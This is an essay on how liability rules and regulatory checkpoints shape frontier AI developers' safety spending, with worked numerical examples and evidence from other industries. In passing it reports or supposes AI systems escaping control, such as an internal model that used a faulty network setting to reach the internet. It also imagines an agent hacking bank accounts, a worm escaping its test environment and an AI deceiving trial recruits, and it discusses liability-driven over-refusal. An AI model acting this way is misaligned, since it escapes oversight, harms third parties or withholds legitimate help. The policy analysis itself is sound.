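# Liability and checkpoints for frontier AI: what developers are led to do when they control the threshold

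## Liability, checkpoints and the threshold between them

A company that builds highly capable AI models can harm people who never dealt with it, for example if its model breaks into computers or helps someone else do so. Two kinds of legal rule give the company a reason to prevent this. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A *checkpoint* is a rule that makes a developer pause, test, wait or seek approval before continuing with a model that has crossed a *threshold*. The threshold is a measured level of, for example, the computing power used in training, the model's score on a test of dangerous skills, or the company's revenue. Economists were comparing payment after harm with control beforehand long before modern AI. AI is unusual in how often the developer itself decides where the threshold lies, or has the only tools for measuring whether a model has crossed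 it.

If both rules work, they do so by raising *safety investment*, which is the money a developer spends, or the speed it gives up, to make serious harm less likely. The money buys testers, security staff and safeguards. Lost speed is harder to see in the accounts. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts how an internal model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet in September 2026. The company paused some of its training while it strengthened its defences, and much of what it gave up by pausing was time.

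*Frontier developers* are companies that train the most advanced AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much. Most of the statute's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year.

### One model, from training to accident

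Because intention counts in California, such a company becomes a frontier developer there on the day it begins training its next model, before there is any model to inspect. It does not have to stop for a check at that point, though a stricter rule could require one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's models gain in capability.

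A developer may already owe damages at this stage, before it has released the model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this with a case in which researchers testing what an unfinished model can do ask it for a sophisticated computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.

Next the company gives the model to its own engineers, who use it to build the successor. California requires a large developer to explain publicly how it reviews the risks before extensive internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a pause of 60 to 90 days at this point, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Liability has little effect on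 internal use as long as nothing gets outside the company, because nobody outside has a loss to sue over.

The next checkpoint is release. In California the company must publish a report on the model before or at launch, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards) and incident reports. These are weak checkpoints because developers must assess and disclose risks but don't need an official's approval. Federal practice has moved further. A presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary review before launch, with no authority to block a model, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier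 Models* (2026). By December Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach as approval in all but name, and three bills in Congress would give the government an explicit power to block models.

Some months after release, a user tells the model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer has already passed its checkpoints, and the account holders sue. What they have to prove depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the court decides how much care was reasonable. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the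 use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI might conceivably join that list, though they note that courts are slow to add to it. There is also very little case law on general-purpose models, so a developer planning its budget today has to guess at the standard.

Liability matters before any damages are paid. Damages that a company pays in the third year prevent harm only if the prospect of paying them changed a decision it made in the first year.

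### Payment afterwards or control beforehand

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the comparison its standard form in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), which names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape suit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) had already set out the theory and illustrated it with everyday examples.

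When a man fells a tree in his backyard, next to a neighbour's garage, no authority could know as much about the tree as he does, so it makes sense to leave the decision to him and hold him liable for any damage. By contrast, an authority can find out the right way to pasteurise milk and impose it on everybody. A frontier developer looks more like the man with the tree, because it sees its models before anyone else does, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the outside world cannot see what goes on there. That favours liability. But a developer with better information can still misjudge the danger. If each company acts on its own estimate, the one that most underrates the danger will be the keenest to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder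 tends to be the one who overvalued the prize.

Limits on ability to pay, by contrast, weaken the case for liability. Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* when its assets are too small to cover the harm it may cause. Shavell gives dam collapses and nuclear accidents as examples, and notes that even large firms can be judgment-proof. The richest AI developers could pay for most accidents, but no developer can pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to guard against catastrophic damage beyond that amount.

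Some injurers are also never sued. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither, and when harm is spread thinly across many people, no single victim may find a lawsuit worthwhile. Similarly, someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. A checkpoint has the advantage here too, because it applies whether or not anyone can trace the harm.

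A liability system costs nothing to run until somebody is hurt, while a regulator must be paid even in years without harm. Once victims sue, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar they receive, according to estimates that Shavell cites. There are few frontier developers, so inspecting them would not take a large agency, although Lorica doubts that governments can hire enough people who understand the systems. For harms on the scale that worries legislators, running costs probably matter least of the four considerations, because a testing office costs little compared with a billion dollars of damage.

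The 1983 model puts ability to pay and escape from suit into a single expression. A party spends *x* on care. An accident would do harm *h*, and its probability *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society is the one that makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. But a party with assets *y*, which victims would sue with probability *q*, looks at a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

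A liable party can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and a suit has an even chance of succeeding. The developer then expects to pay $25 billion if the accident happens, a twentieth of the damage, and it will decide how much to invest in safety based on that smaller amount.

A regulator can demand more care than that, but Shavell's regulator knows only the average risk, not each party's. It therefore has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. In his numerical example, the harm a party might do ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard is $86.12 of spending on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65% chance.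 At $60,000 and 50%, the standard does better.

Using both instruments is often better than using either alone. In the $80,000 case, the regulator can lower the standard to $70 because most parties will spend more than that anyway for fear of being sued. At $60,000 and 50%, that fear is too weak to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so liability adds nothing. In the model, then, neither instrument is always better. For frontier AI, where the developer knows most but might be unable to pay and hard to sue, the model suggests combining a checkpoint with liability, and relying more on the checkpoint as the possible harm grows.

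That advice assumes that the regulator chooses the standard, as in Shavell's model, but in AI the developer often chooses it. The advantage is that the developer can use knowledge that the regulator lacks. However, the developer also expects to pay only a twentieth of the damage, which weakens its incentive to choose a strict standard.

### Five powers over a threshold

*Control of the threshold* is a bundle of five powers, and a developer may hold some of them without the others.

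Somebody has to choose what the threshold measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could make its model more capable at that stage without changing its pretraining loss. Somebody must then set the level at which the checkpoint begins to apply. Even an excellent measure has no effect if the level is so high that no model will reach it for years.

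Taking the measurement is a separate job, and outsiders have begun to share it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined how far AI was speeding up research there. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to protect commercially useful information. As a result, the public cannot check the measurement. More outside measurements are on the way. In September 2026 the leading developers signed an accord at the White House that keeps federal oversight self-regulatory, as Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The developers themselves must hire external auditors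 by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A test result seldom settles by itself whether a developer has met a threshold, so somebody has to interpret it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic declared it had met one of its own thresholds, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company used its discretion to reach the less convenient answer, but it could also have used that discretion to wait.

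Last, somebody can *revise the rule*. This may be the strongest of the five, since a developer that can rewrite a threshold can undo an inconvenient one just as it starts to bind.

The California statute shows how the power to set thresholds can be split between the legislature and developers. The legislature set the computing-power threshold that determines who is a frontier developer, but the statute requires large developers to write thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

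| Power | Threshold of computing power | Thresholds of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Legislature | Large developer |
| Setting the level | Legislature | Large developer |
| Taking the reading | Developer, from its own training records | Large developer, with such outside help as its framework provides for |
| Interpreting the result | Developer at first, for instance on which later training to count | Large developer |
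| Revising the rule | Legislature, on yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | Large developer, which must publish its reasons within 30 days |

Of the five powers over a threshold, the legislature holds three for the computing threshold, while a large developer holds all five for its capability thresholds, though it must make those thresholds public and may not make misleading statements. Lawmakers evidently saw some of the difficulty, because California requires the department, when advising on the statute's definitions, to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

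Any such rule raises two questions. The first is whether it increases safety investment, or whether the developer satisfies or avoids it while spending what it would have spent anyway. The second is whether it shifts advantage between firms. A threshold burdens only some companies, and a test that an established firm can easily afford may stop a newcomer. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The same checkpoint might make every large developer safer and also protect those developers from competition.

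## How liability changes what a developer spends on safety

A developer that has to pay for accidents will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. Its spending therefore depends on how much it stands to lose, which may be far less than the harm an accident would cause.

The example uses Shavell's sum, now with *H* for the harm, *W* for the developer's assets and *q* for the chance that victims can make it pay:

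*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *W*)

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the chance of an accident is 1%, and spending lowers it along a curve:

*p*(*x*) = 1% × e^(−*x*/$100 million)

On this curve every $69 million halves the remaining risk, so the first safeguards achieve the most and each later one achieves less.

A developer that has more than $100 billion and is certain to pay bears the full loss. It spends about $230 million on safety, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. This is also the best result for society, because spending another million dollars on safety would prevent less than a million dollars of expected harm.

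A developer with $20 billion spends only about $69 million on safety and leaves a 0.5% risk of an accident. Spending another million would prevent about $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only about $1 million, because it loses the same $20 billion whether the damage comes to $20 billion or $100 billion. This is called the judgment-proof problem. If there is also only an even chance that victims can make the developer pay, its expected loss from an accident falls to $10 billion, and it spends nothing on safety because even the first million would barely pay for itself.

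| Developer | Safety investment | Risk left | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets above $100 billion, certain to pay | $230 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Assets of $20 billion, certain to pay | $69 million | 0.5% | $500 million |
| Assets of $20 billion, even chance of paying | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion |

Some of this investment is time spent on further testing. If each week of delay costs a developer $50 million, $230 million pays for more than a month of testing and $69 million for about ten days.

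The example also assumes that the developer knows the curve. A developer that believed the initial risk was 0.1% instead of 1% would spend nothing on safety, no matter how rich it was.

### When care is a defence

The developer in the example faces strict liability. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and courts set reasonable care at $230 million, the best amount for society. Every developer might then spend that much and be safe from suit.

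The developer with $20 billion does not comply with the standard, because complying would cost it $230 million and breaching would cost it an expected $169 million. If it breaches, it goes back to spending $69 million on safety and accepts a 0.5% chance of losing $20 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Complying is cheaper only for developers with more than about $37 billion.

Developers gain more from taking enough care under negligence than under strict liability, because enough care removes the payment altogether instead of only making it less likely. But the $20 billion developer would have to spend $161 million on extra care to escape a payment worth only $100 million.

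A developer with $50 billion in assets would spend $161 million under strict liability, leaving a risk of 0.2%. Its expected liability is again $100 million, but meeting the negligence standard now costs only another $69 million, so the developer complies and the risk falls to 0.1%. Negligence therefore produces more care than strict liability when assets are between $37 billion and $100 billion, and the same amount when they are below $37 billion.

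A court could get the poorer developer to spend more on safety by setting a lower standard of care. If the standard were $165 million, the $20 billion developer would meet it, because a breach would cost slightly more, $169 million. The risk would then be 0.19% instead of 0.5%. But the richest developers would also spend only $165 million.

### Strict liability or negligence for AI

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is for now the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and was one of van der Merwe's co-authors, thinks courts should mostly keep negligence and develop it.

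Insolvency is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons. He imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the second is more profitable, and its disaster would cost five trillion dollars rather than one trillion. Under strict liability the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence it does have a reason, because a jury might excuse a developer that had taken the safer course. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's chief lawyer can tell the management that good testing offers some protection against ruin.

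His more detailed example shows the limits of this argument. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Society does best with the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, which costs it $60 million including the 1% chance of losing $5 billion. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule leads the developer to choose that one instead, because it then avoids liability and pays only $50 million.

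But no liability rule limited to the developer's own assets will make it buy the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. If the developer did nothing for safety, it would face a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of only $100 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but on his figures the incentive is large enough only for the cheaper one.

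Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that a general-purpose model helps many people who never pay its developer, and strict liability would charge the developer for all the harm without crediting it for that help. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice uses the skill to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay for that, and thinks none should. Or suppose users ask which doses of a common medicine are safe. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused the answer would train its model to refuse far too often. The money spent on that training might look like safety investment, but much of it would only deprive people of useful information.

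Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the case for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He describes the risk from frontier models as a cost that developers impose on other people, like pollution, and wants developers to bear it. If AI also brings benefits that its makers cannot charge for, he would reward those with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change particular decisions. A heavily subsidised developer would still have its model refuse the question about medicine if the answer could only lead to lawsuits.

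Weil's (2025) strongest objection to negligence, in *The Case for AI Liability*, is that courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects judges in AI cases to ask similarly whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. If so, negligence liability gives developers little reason to invent better techniques, which matters because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

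Suppose that established practice in the earlier example costs $100 million. Every developer with more than $100 billion would spend exactly that, leaving a risk of 0.37%, whereas strict liability would have led it to spend $230 million.

Courts do not have to accept established practice, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On that reasoning, releasing a model can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible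 to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

These precedents rebut the claim that negligence law cannot cover a decision to release a model. They don't show that a jury would set the standard at the right level, and the value of a radio is much easier to estimate than that of a new method for supervising AI agents.

The better rule therefore depends on the size of the harm. When a developer can afford to pay for the harm, the main danger is that courts will require too little care, and strict liability avoids this because courts don't have to set a standard of care. When the harm would ruin the developer, strict liability deters much less, and negligence can work somewhat better. Thefts and break-ins by AI agents would mostly be harms a developer could pay for, while the catastrophes that worry legislators would mostly be ruinous. Ramakrishnan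 himself is open to strict liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, because such a malfunction is already good evidence of carelessness.

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by classing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do the use of explosives. The usual test is whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier training is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, and expects the argument to be about the danger. Ramakrishnan is more doubtful, because courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them, and because dangerous capabilities will become more common as more companies learn to build them.

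### What the victims have to prove

A developer can also escape payment if victims cannot prove their case. In the example, even a developer with more than $100 billion spends nothing on safety if it has only a one in ten chance of having to pay. Its expected loss from an accident is $10 billion, the same as that of the $20 billion developer with an even chance of having to pay.

If a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, the account holders lose money but nobody is physically hurt. US negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan warns that victims of AI fraud may have no claim even against a developer that was plainly careless. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

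If the court does recognise a duty, the victims must show that the developer fell short of it and that this failure caused their loss. Causation is harder to prove. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the victims have to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil argues that this will often be impossible, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Kierans and colleagues add that outsiders know little about how developers test and manage their models, which makes it harder to establish liability after an accident.

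Ramakrishnan thinks courts will help victims prove causation. When a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many courts let a jury presume that the customer would have heeded it, since hardly any customer could prove this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar shortcut for proving carelessness, in which a jury could find for victims once they show that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

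Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that its model caused the harm. That is hardest when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access has logs of what users did. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier way of releasing a model. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court might find the decision to publish the weights careless.

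The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but legal experts are not sure that existing law covers an AI agent acting on its own, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software. It is also unclear whether the model's developer or the business that used it should be liable for the damage. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

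Two proposals in Congress follow the two liability rules. A bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. A draft by Representative Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would impose a narrower form of strict liability. The developer would pay if victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could have foreseen it. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the intention a court would infer from the same behaviour in a person, unless the developer could rebut this. Under such a rule, the account holders would not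 need to identify a precaution the developer had missed.

Stronger liability may discourage developers from investing in one part of safety, which is finding out what their models can do. A test that reveals a danger can help victims prove causation later. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to *punitive damages*, paid on top of compensation to punish or deter. Ramakrishnan regards this disincentive as one of the worst features of relying on lawsuits, since society depends on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do.

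Strict liability would not solve this problem. Under negligence, a record of testing is at least some evidence of care. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Under strict liability, that reply would not be a defence, though it might still help the company avoid punitive damages.

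Ramakrishnan's suggested remedies include extra damages for a developer that fails to investigate or disclose the harm it has done, and personal liability for directors who hired no independent investigators before a catastrophe. He thinks neither would fully remove the incentive not to investigate, so he also wants outside parties to have the legal power to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

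### Evidence from other industries

AI litigation is too scarce to show whether developers respond to liability as the model predicts. Older industries offer better evidence, especially on whether companies take fewer precautions when someone else will bear part of the loss.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease only many years later. A large company can hand the dangerous work to a small separate firm, which may have closed or run out of money by the time anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes the changes to liability rules in the early 1970s. They link those changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that companies may often have been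 splitting off hazardous work to protect their assets.

The entry of small firms suggests avoidance but is only indirect evidence of it. Greater liability can also raise established producers' costs, which lets newcomers compete even if they don't plan to escape their debts.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) makes a cleaner comparison. Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Its recoveries show how common the judgment-proof problem is. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of each claim.

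When a subsidiary cannot pay, its parent company may have to. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or was able to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court narrowed this to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. The decision gave parents in some parts of the country new protection, while parents elsewhere already had similar protection. The study compared plants in the two groups before and after the decision. It covered 6,953 parent companies and compared each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

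In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants released 5 to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the comparison group. They also did 15 to 17% less work to reduce pollution from their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Pollution rose because the plants cut back on precautions, not because they produced more, since neither output nor employment changed measurably. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as the judgment-proof account predicts.

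The effect also came mainly from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. Ramakrishnan fears something similar in AI. A developer that has caused a disaster and is awaiting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and it may race ahead, hoping to earn enough to survive.

An increase of 5 to 9% is much smaller than the fivefold rise in risk in the worked example, but the court ruling changed only one part of what these companies stood to lose, since the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in AI. It also suggests a way for a rich frontier developer to limit its liability, since nothing in the economics prevents it from placing its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

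The Texas oil and gas industry included thousands of very small producers that could cause damage they had no means of paying for, which protected them from the full cost of accidents. Texas removed that protection in 2001 by requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

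Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the rule's effects. From March 2002, each firm came under the rule when it renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their dates, and he could compare firms already under the rule with similar firms that were not.

Many small firms left the market. The yearly exit rate rose by about 5 or 6 percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth of firms it rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. Small firms that remained cut production by around 5% when the rule began to apply to them. The American Economic Association notes that the drillers with the worst environmental records were among those that left, and most of the lost production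 moved to larger firms with better records.

Environmental outcomes improved. Departing firms abandoned about 0.025 unplugged wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. The total number of abandoned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of state rules fell by around 23%, with the improvement among small drillers and no clear change among large ones.

Some of the gain came from better behaviour and some from a change in who was drilling. The difference matters for AI policy because making a careless company take more care doesn't have the same drawbacks as forcing it out of the market, particularly when a small company leaves because it is poor rather than careless. Boomhower's figures on abandoned wells are reassuring, since even the firms that left the market abandoned fewer wells than departing firms had before.

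Owners still have an incentive to pass dangerous assets to poorer owners. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil and gas wells earning little revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenues. After the transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, as the Ford School of Public Policy (2026) notes in *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*. An insurance rule therefore has to apply to whoever holds the dangerous asset, which in AI could be a small company running an agent built on someone else's model.

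### Making developers answer for more than they own

Compulsory insurance is the fix with the best record. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital from investors would not be allowed to deploy. This would give the insurer, which is more cautious, a say in the decision and make the developer pay for risk before anyone is hurt. Weil concedes that the requirement is partly regulation before harm occurs. It would also begin only at deployment, which is too late for a worm that escapes during testing.

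Suppose the $20 billion developer in the worked example must insure the full $100 billion, at a premium equal to the expected damage. It now spends $230 million on safety, because each reduction in risk lowers the premium, and pays a premium of $100 million. Its total cost almost doubles, from $169 million to $330 million, but the risk falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

This works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, and the policy covers the whole loss, the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. That would be worse than no insurance, since the uninsured developer spent $69 million on safety to protect its own assets.

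Insurers would have less evidence for pricing the risks of frontier AI than they had in Texas, where they could look at the records of thousands of drillers. There are only a few frontier developers, none has a history of catastrophic losses from which to calculate a premium, and each new model may behave differently from the last. General-purpose models can also go wrong in so many ways that, as Ramakrishnan observes, their possible misuses are hard to foresee and therefore hard to insure against. An insurer could partly make up for this by inspecting the developer's tests and safeguards, but it would need far more access than outsiders usually get. Even then, it might refuse to cover a loss large enough to bankrupt both the developer and itself.

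The US nuclear industry faced this last problem in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited reactor operators' liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues describe. Victims can count on some money, but the cap doesn't limit the damage itself. Weil rejects the act as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe, so developers need to bear the whole risk. In the example, a $20 billion cap would put even the richest developer in the same position as the $20 billion firm, cutting its safety investment from $230 million to $69 million.

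Punitive damages might make developers pay for the largest risks without an insurer. No court can collect for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil would impose them when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits people by deceiving and pressuring them. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that loss would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

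The $2 billion award in this example matches the risk only if a smaller accident is certain to happen. If the chance were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, and the court would have to raise the award to $20 billion to have the same effect. Unless near misses are fairly common, the awards needed will exceed the developer's assets, which is the problem they are supposed to avoid.

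The punitive award needed for each near miss depends on how common near misses are. Suppose they are ten times as likely as the $100 billion catastrophe, and the same precautions reduce both. An award of $8 billion would then raise the $20 billion developer's safety investment to $230 million, and the developer could afford it. If near misses were only four times as likely, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is everything the developer owns. If they were rarer still, no award it could pay would be large enough.

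Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if warning accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. The second possibility deserves more weight than he gives it, because a developer could train a model to stop committing the small frauds that lead to lawsuits without fixing whatever might cause a disaster later.

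The law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He believes that state courts or legislatures could revise the doctrine. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and putting it at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate earlier, without an accident to learn from. That is fair, but regulators, unlike juries, can revise their estimates as evidence comes in.

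A third proposal, from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), is that when one frontier company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies cover the rest. The idea comes from the state funds that US insurers maintain to pay the customers of an insurer that fails. The version that least encourages carelessness has the other companies pay only after the company at fault has exhausted its own resources.

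Suppose there are five developers, each with $20 billion. Together they can pay for the full $100 billion of harm, so the victims are much better off. But the company at fault loses its $20 billion with or without the scheme, so it still chooses to spend $69 million on safety. Any improvement in safety has to come from the other four. At a risk of 0.5%, their combined expected loss from this one company is $400 million. If they could get it to spend $230 million, that loss would fall to $80 million. They could pay the extra $161 million themselves and still come out ahead.

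Friedman expects companies in this position to watch each other, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for keeping AI under control, with an exemption from antitrust law if they need one. This is plausible but untested among AI developers, which would have to open their most secret work to their closest rivals. A company might also prefer to leave the effort to the other three, since it would benefit from their vigilance anyway.

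The formula for dividing the bill also needs work. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure how large a developer is. A company that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe as much as before unless the formula also accounted for what the safeguards achieved.

Pooling also has limits. Friedman gives $125 billion as the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion as the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The five companies in the example could pay for most of the damage from a hurricane like Katrina, but less than 1% of the cost of such a pandemic. The scheme also starts only once a court has found the first company liable, so Friedman accepts that it would have little effect if courts rarely did. If the holders of the emptied bank accounts have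 no claim against the developer whose model took their money, the other four companies would owe nothing either.

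## How a checkpoint changes spending and the decision to cross it

Unlike liability, a checkpoint applies only to models above the threshold. The developer can therefore keep its model below the threshold, cross it and comply, or try to get the threshold or the model's reading changed.

One developer in the worked example has $20 billion and is certain to pay for an accident up to that amount. It plans a model that would cross a threshold. The checkpoint there requires it to invest $230 million in safety and wait 60 days before release, losing $5 million in profit each day.

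| Cost to the developer | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investment | $69 million | $230 million |
| Expected liability | $100 million | $20 million |
| Waiting | Nothing | $300 million |
| Total | $169 million | $550 million |

Crossing the threshold costs the developer $381 million more than staying below it, mostly because of the wait. The developer has to spend $161 million more on safety than it would choose to, but it gets about half of this back because an accident becomes less likely.

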